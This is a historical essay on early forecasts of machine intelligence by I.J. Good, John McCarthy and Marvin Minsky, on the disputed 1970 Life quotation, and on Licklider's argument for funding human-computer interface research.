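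Good's forecast applied only if somebody succeeded within the next 100 years, which he considered "odds on", or more likely than not. If "odds on" meant 70 per cent, and Good was 80 per cent sure of his range given success, he would have given 56 per cent to the years from 1972 to 1989, 30 per cent to success after 2059 or never, and only 14 per cent to every other date, including the seventy years from 1989 to 2059. The 70 and 80 per cent are invented, but any reasonable choice gives a similar result, in which Good allowed for the problem being easy or extremely hard but hardly at all for anything in between.

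His next date appeared in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" that he edited, with Minsky as one of the editorial consultants. In his own chapter, Good proposed starting with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, he thought, one could probably build the equivalent of a baby, and for a little more, the equivalent of the baby Newton. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Muehlhauser quotes Good's guess, offered "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978 and cost 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, which is about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion.

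Good's 1978 date may have come from his earlier forecast, since December 1978 is twenty years after December 1958. He had apparently kept the date and shortened the time remaining to sixteen years.

Good was less specific in his 1965 paper, which he drafted in April 1963 and amended in May 1964. He wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He seems to have given up on 1978 by then, because he expected that the achievements of people working closely with computers "by say 1980" would attract the large grants needed for further development. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived, and again expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. According to Muehlhauser, the date he gave there was about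 1994, plus or minus ten years.

| Published | What Good forecast | Central date | Stated range | Years from publication to central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | About 1979 | About 1972 to 1989, if within a century | 20 |
| 1962 | A machine that designs its successor, and the explosion | 1978 | None for the date | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | None | More likely than not by the end of the century | – |
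| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 | 1984 to 2004 | 24 |

Good's 1959 and 1970 forecasts are not of exactly the same event, since a useful artificial brain might fall short of ultraintelligence. But Good thought a brain would become useful only near the critical size, so he expected the two events to be close together. On that reading, his central date moved about fifteen years later in the eleven years between forecasts, so by his own estimate the goal was further away in 1970 than in 1959. His new central date of 1994 also fell outside the range he had given in 1959, so by 1970 he evidently considered that range too narrow.

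Good's two date ranges for an ultraintelligent machine ended in 1989 and 2004, and no one had built such a machine by either date. His 1965 forecast also failed, but it deserves more leniency because he had called the event only more probable than not.

Good was a Bayesian, a statistician who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in, so he was unusually well equipped to express doubt. Gizmodo reports that he didn't believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability so that he could still learn from any evidence. Yet he never said how confident he was that the machine would arrive within his ranges. He allowed the cost to be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but the time by a factor of only one and a half. These ranges are plausible for a large engineering project whose designers already know what to build, but they leave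 little room for the possibility that his theory of the brain was wrong or that the ape-level machine would itself take many decades. Slow hardware progress might also have delayed the machine, but he had no estimate of how much theory was missing.

### Survival or extinction

In 1959 Good wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He valued research on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. In the 1962 chapter, he said the machines would need to offer useful political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence created. Roanoke College reproduces this line from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*.

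The 1965 paper nevertheless opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". But he conceded that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. If the machine might do as much harm as good, the size of the estimate is no reason to build it early. In 1970 he proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

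Barrat reports that by 1998 Good suspected the word "survival" in his paper's opening sentence should be "extinction", because competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

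## McCarthy's ten-year goal and Minsky's disputed quotation

Good's dates appear in his own papers, but the most extreme forecasts linked to McCarthy and Minsky come from other people. McCarthy supposedly founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. The evidence for that goal is one sentence in a book published 25 years later. Minsky supposedly told a magazine reporter in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but he denied the quotation when he saw it in print. Both men were still optimists, and Minsky made two other forecasts that are not in dispute.

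### The ten-year goal

The roboticist Hans Moravec published the book in 1988. Muehlhauser quotes him as writing that McCarthy started the project "with the then-plausible goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade". Moravec had been a graduate student at the Stanford laboratory in the 1970s, so he may have heard this from McCarthy or from someone who was there at the start. But he arrived years after 1963, and he didn't make clear whether McCarthy had written the goal down, told colleagues about it or only hoped for it.

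A quotation from McCarthy's original funding request to ARPA, which paid for the project from June 1963, would settle whether the project had a ten-year goal. In a later statement of its goals, the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1974) said it had had "the general goal of pursuing research" in AI since July 1963, and gave no deadline. This omission is only weak evidence against a ten-year goal, because by 1974 the ten years had passed without an intelligent machine and the laboratory would have had little reason to mention a goal it had missed.

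A memo from the project's first year gives a better idea of McCarthy's plans at the time. Somebody had proposed landing a 5,000-pound package on Mars to spend a year looking for life. In June 1964, *Computer Control of a Machine for Exploring Mars* (McCarthy, 1964) argued that the package should be a mobile machine with its own computer and sense and motor organs. It also discussed what people could feasibly program the machine to do "given the present state of work on artificial intelligence". McCarthy could have written this even if he expected full intelligence by 1973, because a Mars mission might have flown sooner. The memo is consistent with Moravec's account, but it is equally consistent with McCarthy having been much more cautious.

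The evidence that McCarthy was optimistic is stronger than the evidence that he set a deadline. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Laboratories, described the limits of existing AI programs. McCarthy replied that Pierce was right about present applications but that his general picture was "almost completely false", because he was judging computers by what they could do already. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". At a conference in 2006, McCarthy said the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Muehlhauser, who collected these remarks, guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were similar to Simon's and Minsky's. That seems right, and it makes a ten-year goal believable, but it does not show that he had one.

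### Five to 500 years

By the end of the supposed decade, McCarthy would not name a date. In December 1972, while arguing for ARPA to keep supporting his laboratory, he wrote that human-level intelligence would take between five and five hundred years. He made the range so wide because researchers hadn't yet identified all the main problems, and he thought solving them would take at least one major stroke of genius. If one was enough, the remaining work might take only a few years. But the field might need many discoveries, each depending on the one before, and nobody could say how long those would take.

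McCarthy's better-known version comes from a 1977 article, in which he said that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He said, "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and added that the Einsteins should come first. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, was a huge engineering effort that began after physicists had discovered nuclear fission. McCarthy thought AI still lacked an equivalent discovery, so a large engineering programme would be premature.

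He again gave a range of five to 500 years. The joke has changed as people repeated it. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates it to 1978 and has McCarthy asking for two Maxwells and five Faradays as well.

One can read McCarthy's range as 50 years multiplied or divided by ten, whereas Good had multiplied or divided his 20 years by only one and a half. McCarthy's range better reflects how little anyone knew, but it isn't much of a forecast unless he also said which parts of it were more likely. If he thought success was as likely to take between five and 50 years as between 50 and 500, he was giving even odds of a human-level machine within 50 years. If he thought every year in the range was equally likely, the chance was only about 9 per cent. Since no such machine arrived by 1982, nobody can prove the 1977 version wrong until 2477.

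The lower end of the range means that in 1977 McCarthy would not rule out human-level intelligence by 1982, even though he thought the field lacked essential ideas.

We can't tell from these remarks what McCarthy expected in 1963. Muehlhauser found no example of the range from before 1977, and even the 1972 version came after nine years of difficult research following the project's founding. McCarthy could have started with a ten-year goal and then learned how hard the problem was.

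### Minsky's forecasts of 1961 and 1967

In 1961 Minsky described himself as "very optimistic" about where work on machine problem-solving would lead. "Within our lifetime," he said, "machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 and lived until 2016, so the forecast covered more than half a century. He also said only that machines "may" surpass us, so the forecast would not have been wrong if they never did.

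Minsky made bolder claims about hardware. At the panel discussion with Pierce and McCarthy, he said the IBM 704 might still be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas" if only it had a larger memory, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser points out that a Samsung Galaxy S6 smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as the 704, a 1950s computer. Minsky also offered to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce called these nice bets and asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

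Pierce had found the weak point in Minsky's argument, which did not show how long it would take to write the programs. Minsky treated programming as the main obstacle, as the Dartmouth proposal had, but the missing programs might have taken two years to write or a hundred.

By 1967 Minsky had dropped the "may". In the opening pages of a textbook on the theory of computation, he wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would still be closed to machines and researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of making machines intelligent. He published this under his own name in a book he had time to revise, so it is the best evidence of what he expected in the late 1960s.

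A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, which puts the deadline between 1992 and 1997. Minsky qualified his forecast with "few" and "substantially", and it covered only intellect, not physical skills. It still failed. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, but machines could not yet hold an ordinary conversation. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game, began in 1991. A former judge wrote in American Heritage that he could always tell after a couple of questions whether he was talking to a computer or a person.

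### The article in *Life*

The forecast most often quoted against Minsky appeared in the American magazine *Life* on 20 November 1970, in an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, which was separate from McCarthy's laboratory. In the article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, the journalist Brad Darrach (1970) reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, tell jokes, grease cars, "play office politics" and get into a fight. The machine would then start to educate itself, reach genius level within a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

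This is far more than Minsky had claimed in print. The machine would match an ordinary adult in both physical and intellectual work, then quickly go on to something like Good's intelligence explosion. It would also arrive between 1973 and 1978, a shorter wait than Good had ever expected.

Darrach wrote that he checked the prophecy with other AI researchers. Many thought Minsky's timetable "somewhat wishful", and a common reply was "give us 15 years", which would have meant 1985. According to Darrach, they all agreed that such a machine would come and could wipe out war and poverty. He did not name anyone who gave him the 15-year figure.

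Some researchers probably did tell him something of the kind. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years. But 42 per cent expected them to take more than 50 years, and the *Life* article gave little sense of how common such caution was in the field. Darrach did mention doubters, including computer scientists who thought talk of independent machines was "cybernetic hoopla". He described most of these as engineers preoccupied with hardware.

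### How reliable was Darrach?

Darrach opened his article with a demonstration in which a scientist typed an order to push a block off a platform. The robot rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into each room, until it found the platform. The platform was too high for its wheels, so it fetched a ramp from across the room, drove up it and pushed the block off. Darrach wrote that he got gooseflesh when he realised that the robot was "thinking the same thing I am thinking".

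Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of the robot, said that Darrach saw nothing of the sort. He told the historian Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, that his group was changing from one computer to another the whole time Darrach was there and "never demonstrated anything for him". Another historian, Daniel Crevier, wrote that the robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors". The robot had in fact performed the feat with the ramp in October 1969. If Raphael was right, Darrach wrote as if he had watched an experiment he had only heard about.

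The article also has mistakes that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled Shakey, the robot's name, as "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". He also claimed that with the right devices and some basic instructions the robot could travel around the moon for months without help from Earth, laying plank bridges over crevices. McCarthy had proposed research towards a mobile machine for Mars six years earlier, but Darrach was describing an existing robot, which had trouble with corridors.

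These faults don't all count equally against the Minsky quotation. A reporter can misspell a name and still take accurate notes. An invented demonstration is much more serious, because a writer who makes up an event may also make up a quotation. Raphael also complained that many of the quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". A quotation taken out of context, unlike an imaginary one, still has some value as evidence because the person actually said the words. Raphael worked in California and was not in a position to know what Minsky had said at MIT.

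### Minsky's denial

Crevier reported that Minsky "vehemently denied" the three-to-eight-year statement when he saw it in print, and sent out a letter denouncing the article. McCorduck described the letter as a long rebuttal that denied the quotations attributed to Minsky. Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy. Without the text, it is hard to know whether Minsky denied the whole conversation or only the number of years, or whether he offered his own forecast instead.

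Minsky gave his fullest surviving account of the quotation in an interview in a 1997 book edited by David Stork. He said that the quotation was "made up" and that he had believed in "realism" at the time. He summarised that view with McCarthy's remark that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years.

Minsky's 1970 denial deserves more weight than his later explanation. The deadline was still years away, so he was not trying to escape a forecast that had already failed. He had other reasons to be embarrassed, since colleagues and sponsors read the magazine, but his quick denial still counts in his favour. He described his "realism" about 27 years after the article, when it was clear that no such machine had appeared in the 1970s, and people easily remember their old expectations as closer to what happened. The earliest example Muehlhauser found of Minsky quoting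 McCarthy's range is from 1981. McCarthy was using a similar range by 1972, so Minsky could have known it in 1970, but nobody has shown that he did.

Minsky's textbook makes his recollection hard to accept. He was convinced in 1967 that a generation would be enough, so he would have had to change his mind a great deal within three years to think the work might take 400 years.

But the textbook is also difficult to reconcile with *Life*. A generation from 1967 runs into the 1990s, while the magazine quoted him as promising the machine by 1978 at the latest. Within three years, he would have had to move his forecast up by about fifteen or twenty years and add physical skills that he had previously left out. Darrach also reported that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach it took a page of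 instructions to make the machine understand that when Mary had a little lamb "she didn't have it for lunch". It is hard to believe that someone working on that problem expected a machine to read Shakespeare within eight years. He might have, if he committed the first-step fallacy of believing that success with nursery rhymes would lead smoothly to everything else.

Some evidence supports Darrach, but it comes from his own reporting. He attributed several similar remarks to Minsky, including that the process of machines designing better machines "could get out of control" and that the machines might "keep us as pets". These remarks make the prophecy sound less out of character. The story that other researchers commented on Minsky's timetable also comes from Darrach.

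Danny Hillis, who later became a computer designer, is a more independent witness to the mood at MIT. He told McCorduck that when he visited the laboratory as a freshman in 1974, AI was in a state of "explosive growth" and general-purpose intelligence did not seem far off. The problems looked harder when he joined as a graduate student a few years later. His account suggests that a short timeline would not have shocked people around Minsky, though he was recalling a student impression formed four years after the article.

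Darrach may also have exaggerated something Minsky said. The range in Minsky's later account starts at four years, which falls within the quoted three to eight. If Minsky told Darrach that the machine might take anywhere from a few years to a few centuries, Darrach could have reported only the few years to make the story more dramatic. No direct evidence supports this, but it would explain both why Darrach had a number and why Minsky was so angry.

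On balance, the quotation is too doubtful to use as Minsky's forecast. His 1967 statement is a better choice, and it is also bold. It sets the deadline for his documented forecast in the mid-1990s rather than 1978.

### What the laboratories worked on

ARPA's generous funding makes it difficult to infer what McCarthy and Minsky really expected from what their laboratories did. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Minsky recalled that from about 1963 the agency gave him a million dollars a year, so much that it took him a while to work up to spending it. Most managers have to decide between projects, he said, but "I never had to make a choice." McCarthy's project spent $9.2 million of ARPA's money in its first ten years. A director with such a budget could pursue modest and very ambitious projects at the same time, whatever timeline he expected.

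*Project Technical Report* (McCarthy, Feigenbaum and Samuel, 1968) described work at Stanford on speech recognition, symbolic computation, scientific hypothesis formation and hand-eye systems. The hand-eye system connected a television camera and a mechanical arm to a computer. Picking up a block was difficult because a program had to do more than detect one in a picture. It had to find the block among other objects and determine its exact position and orientation. Another program used this information to decide where to reach and how to turn the hand, so any error in it would also misdirect the arm.

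*The Stanford Hand-Eye Project* (Feldman, 1969) described the goal as a system capable of "interesting perceptual-motor behavior", which was far more modest than a fully intelligent machine. The project attracted about ten graduate students once the laboratory had solved its main hardware problems. By 1974, when McCarthy's supposed decade had just ended, vision programs worked fairly well on objects with flat faces, but researchers had barely started on natural scenes, in which most things are curved or irregular.

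MIT had attempted something similar in 1966 with its Summer Vision Project. Papert planned for the laboratory's summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system, each taking a piece of the problem. Their programs would first divide a camera picture into likely objects and background, later describe the objects, and finally name them by matching them against a list of known things. Skinner's (2012) history of AI, *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, mentions the project as an early effort to represent visual data in a computer.

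The summer project did not produce a system that could recognise ordinary objects, and vision became a long-term research problem. Three years later it was still one of the group's main subjects, and *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) described the work in detail. The project is probably better evidence of optimism at MIT than the *Life* article, because somebody had to decide how much students could do in a few weeks. But the plan covered only one part of one ability, and Papert could have been wildly wrong about how long vision would take without having a date in mind for a complete artificial mind.

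The laboratory's funding requests were also less dramatic than Darrach's article in *Life*. A month later, in December 1970, Minsky and Papert (1970) gave vision its own chapter in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, and their immediate goals included practical systems for "visually-controlled automatic manipulation" and for solving problems in the physical world. A machine would need these skills to grease a car, but a funding application concentrates on what a laboratory can deliver soon, so the proposal can't show what Minsky expected by 1978.

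Even the practical goals proved difficult. A year later, in the *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, the laboratory reported that its robotics research had been extremely productive for AI but had not done enough to stimulate "practical developments in the area of advanced automation". It offered to design a small robotics laboratory that other centres could copy to start the applied research themselves.

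## Licklider's case for interface research before intelligent machines

While McCarthy and Minsky worked on making machines intelligent, Licklider asked what people should do with computers in the meantime. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) granted that machines might eventually outthink people, but argued that the wait would be long enough to make a partnership between people and computers worth building. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate of 1980 rather than making a forecast of his own.

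### A partner instead of a tool

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. Only one kind of insect pollinates the fig tree, and its larva feeds inside the fig, so neither species can do without the other. He wanted people and computers to depend on each other in a similar way. Ordinary tools only extended a person's arm or eye, and in newer automated systems people mostly did the jobs engineers had failed to automate. He knew one such system, the SAGE air-defence network, from his work at MIT. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, quotes his 1958 complaint that SAGE was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine".

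Batch processing ruled out any partnership between people and computers. Licklider imagined a commander directing a battle with a computer, who formulates his problem today and sees a programmer tomorrow. The next week the computer spends five minutes assembling the program and 47 seconds calculating, then prints twenty feet of numbers that only suggest something else to try. By then the battle is over. Licklider also thought that many less urgent problems were hard to state fully in advance, and that people would solve them faster by trying things out with a computer that exposed the flaws in their reasoning.

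Licklider told Aspray and Norberg (1988), in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, about a model he used to run on an analogue computer, which represents quantities as voltages. The computer solved the model thirty times a second, so he could turn a knob and watch the result change. When he programmed the same model on a cheap digital computer, one run took two and a half days.

### Where the 1980 date came from

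Licklider thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of the things people then considered exclusively human. As evidence he mentioned a program by Herbert Gelernter that proved geometry theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high-school students and made similar mistakes. To avoid arguing with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", he conceded that in the distant future thinking would belong to machines alone. The word "other" more naturally means that Licklider counted himself as an enthusiast, though Kita takes it to mean enthusiasts other than the researchers Licklider had just cited. Minsky had attended Licklider's seminar at Harvard, and Licklider had hired both Minsky and McCarthy as consultants at Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the acoustics firm where he worked.

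This concession did little to weaken Licklider's case, because he needed to show only that there would be "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together made the main intellectual advances. He cited "a multidisciplinary study group" on the Air Force's future research problems, which had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do "much thinking or problem solving of military significance". Counting from 1960, he allowed "say, five years" to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

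Licklider didn't name the group, but Kita traces the estimate to a study that the National Academy of Sciences ran for the Air Research and Development Command. Licklider gave an oral report there in November 1958 on behalf of the Committee on the Roles of Men in Future Air Force Systems. In that report, he used almost the same words about problem solving of military significance, but said it would take 10 to 20 years.

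Ten to twenty years from 1958 is 1968 to 1978, so the date in the 1960 paper is roughly the late end of that range. The early end would have weakened Licklider's case, since five years of development would have left only three years of use. The committee may have settled on the later date by the end of its work, or Licklider may have simplified the range. He acknowledged with "10 or 500" that the period of use might be shorter, but even ten years would have lasted until 1975.

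AI was a tiny part of the study. According to *Harnessing the Genie*, a history of the Air Force's scientific forecasting, about 300 people contributed over the summers of 1957 and 1958 at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. They dealt mainly with aircraft, missiles, propulsion and, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, space. The contract for the final report specified the period from 1958 to 1978. That time frame may explain the estimate's upper limit, because people asked to look twenty years ahead may put a difficult development near the end without much reason to choose that year.

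The 1980 date is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers expected. It isn't good evidence of what Licklider expected either, although he had spoken for the committee and evidently found its estimate usable. The date also concerned military problem solving, which is much less than human-level machine intelligence. Licklider used it very differently from the way Simon used his dates, because if the study group was too optimistic about AI, people would have even longer to benefit from symbiosis.

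### How Licklider spent his time

Licklider still had to show that a computer without much intelligence could help people think. He looked for a study of how scientists and engineers spend their working hours, similar to the studies factories made of manual labour, but found none. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record how he spent his own.

Licklider spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He plotted graphs for hours, or told an assistant how to plot them, and saw the answer as soon as they were finished. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he calculated for several hours to make the results comparable and then needed only a few seconds to find what he wanted to know. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose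 problems according to how much clerical work they involved.

If a computer had done all this preparation instantly, Licklider could have done nearly seven times as much thinking in the same hours, since 100 divided by 15 is 6.7. If it had only halved the preparation, he could have done about 1.7 times as much. Neither of these large gains required a machine that could think.

The evidence is thin, however. Licklider was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. He gave up the detailed log he had planned because he soon noticed that he was mainly keeping records. Some of the preparation may also have been more useful than it looked. In the 1988 interview he remembered that he often knew how a piece of work would come out before he had quite finished it, which suggests that he was learning from the drudgery.

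He also told Aspray and Norberg about a case in which the drudgery clearly hindered the work. His student Jerry Elkind had plotted experimental results on about a hundred sheets of graph paper, but nobody could see them all at once. They marked the points with heavy blobs, laid the sheets on the floor of an MIT building and looked down from a mezzanine, from which the pattern was obvious.

### Who would do what

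Licklider divided the work according to what people and computers were each good at. People would choose the goals, ask the questions, think up hypotheses and judge the results. They would also deal with situations that were each very unlikely but that he thought were, together, too common for a designer to ignore. For example, a person might vaguely remember a relevant publication from around 1947, and the computer would find it.

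Licklider expected the computer to turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data, run simulations and plot the results in whatever form the person wanted. It would do "the routinizable, clerical operations that fill the intervals between decisions". Where there was enough information for a statistical analysis, it could also make simple evaluations of possible courses of action. It would help with diagnosis and recognising patterns, but only in a secondary role.

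Licklider's plan was more cautious than Simon's. In 1957 Simon had expected heuristic programs to take on executives' ill-structured problems, whereas Licklider left the structuring of problems to people. But he didn't claim that this division was permanent, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

### What had to be built first

None of the equipment or programs for this partnership existed, so Licklider listed what was missing. The first obstacle was that a large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. He proposed time-sharing. He envisioned a "thinking center", 10 or 15 years away, that would combine a library with a shared computer, and then a network of such centers linked by communication lines. Falling prices would also help. By the early 1960s his group at BBN reckoned that the computing power a given sum could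 buy doubled every two years. He concluded that researchers developing something for use in eight years should work on a machine 16 times as good as users could currently afford, because eight years contain four doublings.

Memory was another difficulty. Storing a good part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at 1960 prices, billions of dollars. Licklider proposed to store only the numbers and references and to leave the rest in books, which he admired as pieces of engineering. The computer also had to find things without searching its whole memory. He described trie memory, a scheme by his BBN colleague Edward Fredkin in which each letter of a word points to where the computer should look for the next. To find "many", the computer follows the path for "man" and takes one more step. Words that begin alike share storage, so the scheme becomes more efficient as the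 memory grows.

Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle. People give each other goals, such as driving from Boston to Los Angeles, without listing every turn, but programmers had to give computers every step. Researchers could write problem-solving programs that worked out the steps, as Newell and Simon were attempting, or prepare many small routines that a user would call by name and string together like words. Licklider considered the second approach simpler and likely to work sooner, but said researchers had neglected it.

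Licklider judged input and output equipment the least advanced of all. Most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter, and he knew of no equipment as convenient as a pencil and pad. He wanted a desk surface on which a person and a computer could both write and draw, and a large wall display for teams. He also discussed speech, partly because generals could not be expected to take time off to learn to type. Real conversation would need a vocabulary of about 2,000 words. Two or three years earlier this had seemed ten or fifteen years away, but some researchers now thought it would take only five. They were too optimistic, since speech recognition was still a research subject at McCarthy's laboratory in 1968.

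Recognising speech and reading handwriting are themselves AI problems, so if AI proved harder than expected, parts of the interface would be late too. Licklider's guesses are also hard to reconcile, because he allowed five years to develop symbiosis but 10 or 15 for the thinking centre, though he may have expected simple forms of symbiosis well before the full version.

### How near a date defeats the argument?

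A simple model, a reconstruction that Licklider did not write down himself, shows how his case depends on when intelligent machines arrive. Suppose they arrive after *T* years, and the interface takes five years to build and becomes worthless once they arrive. People then get *T* − 5 years of use from it, or none if *T* is five or less.

If each of the five years of development costs the same amount, the project breaks even when the *T* − 5 years of use together return five times that amount. Each year of use must therefore return, on average, at least 5/(*T* − 5) of the cost of a year of development.

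| Intelligent machines arrive after | Years of use | Value each year of use must have, in years of development cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 | Cannot break even |
| 8 years | 3 | 1.67 |
| 15 years | 10 | 0.50 |
| 20 years | 15 | 0.33 |
| 505 years | 500 | 0.01 |

The 20-year row uses the study group's date, and the rows for 15 and 505 years use Licklider's "10 or 500". His case holds up easily in all three. The difference between 20 years and 505 hardly matters to the decision, so he didn't need to be precise about it. The rows for three and eight years use the timeline that *Life* attributed to Minsky in 1970. At three years, the interface is finished two years too late. At eight, it can still be worth building, but only if it is very useful, and any delay in building it would take up most of the time left to use it.

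Licklider's case for building the interface would fail only for someone confident that intelligent machines would arrive soon. Suppose the interface takes five years to develop and intelligent machines are equally likely to arrive in three years or in twenty. The interface would either be finished too late to be useful or provide 15 years of use, for an average of 7.5 years. Its development would be justified if each year of use were worth at least two-thirds of a year of development. Someone who accepted McCarthy's later range of five to 500 years would have had good reason to build it.

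### Would intelligent machines make the interface useless?

The model's harshest assumption is that the interface loses all its value when intelligent machines arrive. Ivan Sutherland, who wrote the pioneering drawing program Sketchpad at MIT, argued for something close to this in 1965. He considered a "semi-automated mathematical laboratory" in which a computer helped a mathematician prove theorems. In a talk that Kita quotes, he said the laboratory would be "useless" if AI researchers then built a machine that could prove new theorems by itself.

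That is true of the parts that help a person carry out a proof. But someone still has to tell the machine which theorems are worth proving, and mathematicians will want to understand the proof and check that it answers the question they meant to ask. These are communication problems, and a more intelligent machine may make some of them harder by producing longer and stranger proofs. Sutherland expected future computers to deal directly with the real world, which he noted would include human beings.

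Licklider's point about language suggests the same thing, because people who give intelligent machines goals rather than steps need a good way to express those goals and find out what the machine is doing about them. Good's requirement that an ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it also assumes that the two can communicate.

In the model, even a small lasting value makes a large difference. Suppose the interface keeps a fifth of its yearly value after intelligent machines arrive, and people use it until fifty years after the project began. If the machines arrive in year three and the interface is ready in year five, the remaining 45 years are worth as much as nine years of full use. A fifth is only an illustration, and an interface designed for one generation of machines might not suit the next. If nobody needed or was able to direct the machines, the surviving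 value could be zero. But unless we assume something like that, a short timeline is a reason to change what interface researchers work on, but doesn't show that they should stop.

### What he did at ARPA

In 1962 Licklider got government money to act on his argument. ARPA had taken on the task of improving military command and control, and a report it commissioned in 1961 set automation as the ultimate goal, though it said people would still have to do most of the information processing. The report did not mention time-sharing, which Licklider made his priority at IPTO. His office had more money for computing than all other federal funding agencies combined, according to the encyclopedia entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*.

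Licklider divided his funding among a few organisations. Kita counts nine in 1963, eight of which had some connection with time-sharing. At MIT he backed Project MAC, whose initials stood for both its aim, Machine-Aided Cognition, and its means, Multiple-Access Computer. He paid the System Development Corporation in Santa Monica to convert a large military computer to time-sharing. He also funded Engelbart's group, but asked it to connect a display to the Santa Monica machine instead of using its own computer. He did not fund BBN because he wanted to avoid a conflict of interest.

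Licklider supported AI research as well as interface research. In 1961, when symbiosis and AI were competing for Air Force money, he recommended funding both. Four of his nine organisations received money for AI, and all four were also working on time-sharing. He was careful about what he promised the military in return, saying only that AI researchers were working on problems basic to command and control. Supporting both was consistent with his 1960 paper, since he thought the wait for intelligent machines might be 10 years or 500, and that uncertainty was a reason to fund both kinds of work.

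Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he had a mental outline of everything interactive computing would need, and gave each contractor some part of it. He wanted "a supply of parts and methods and techniques" from which different people would build different systems, and did not expect the pieces to fit together into one. In April 1963 he sent his contractors a memo addressed to the members of an "Intergalactic Computer Network", and spent three of its eight pages imagining a psychologist at work on linked computers with a screen, a light pen and a typewriter. But he left the network itself for later, because getting the individual machines to run was hard enough.

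Kita thinks Licklider's reputation as the founder of graphical, interactive computing is undeserved for these years, because the time-sharing systems he favoured could not support good graphics. Wesley Clark, who had designed the experimental computers that first impressed Licklider, opposed time-sharing at MIT because of its limitations. The criticism is fair for graphics, but the first obstacle Licklider listed in 1960 was the cost of tying up a whole computer, and a shared machine with typewriters could serve many people years before each of them could have a good display. By his own reasoning, it made sense to start early with a crude interface.

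Licklider left in 1964 and recommended Sutherland as his successor. Sutherland expected machines to replace the partnership between people and computers in the "distant future", but in the meantime he made computer graphics one of the office's main subjects.

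## How expected machine intelligence affected interface research

Licklider thought intelligent machines were far enough away that better interfaces were worth building in the meantime. Jonathan Grudin, an interface researcher who has written several histories of his field, argues that many AI researchers expected machines to match people much sooner. They therefore saw little point in improving screen layouts, command names or text editors, since the machines could deal with any remaining problems themselves. Grudin also claims that AI and human-computer interaction (HCI) competed for money and students: "When AI was ascendant, HCI languished; during AI 'winters,' HCI thrived."

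These claims need different evidence. To show that short timelines turned people against interface research, a historian would look for AI researchers giving that reason. But competition for money could make one field shrink as the other grew even if everyone expected intelligent machines to be 500 years away.

### Grudin's evidence

Grudin arranges the history by AI's good and bad periods.

| Period | AI, according to Grudin | Interface research, according to Grudin |
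|---|---|---|
| Around 1960 | A short lull after disappointing early programs | MIT's Lincoln Laboratory looks for new uses for its big computers, and Sutherland writes Sketchpad on one of them |
| Mid-1960s to mid-1970s | Generous funding and bold forecasts | Slow progress, with difficulty attracting money and students |
| Mid-1970s to early 1980s | A winter of almost a decade | New laboratories at Xerox, IBM, Digital, Bell Labs and elsewhere, and a professional society, SIGCHI, in 1982 |
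| Rest of the 1980s | A second boom | AI gets most of the funding and press attention |
| 1990s | Another winter | Many computer science departments start teaching HCI and hire people to do it |

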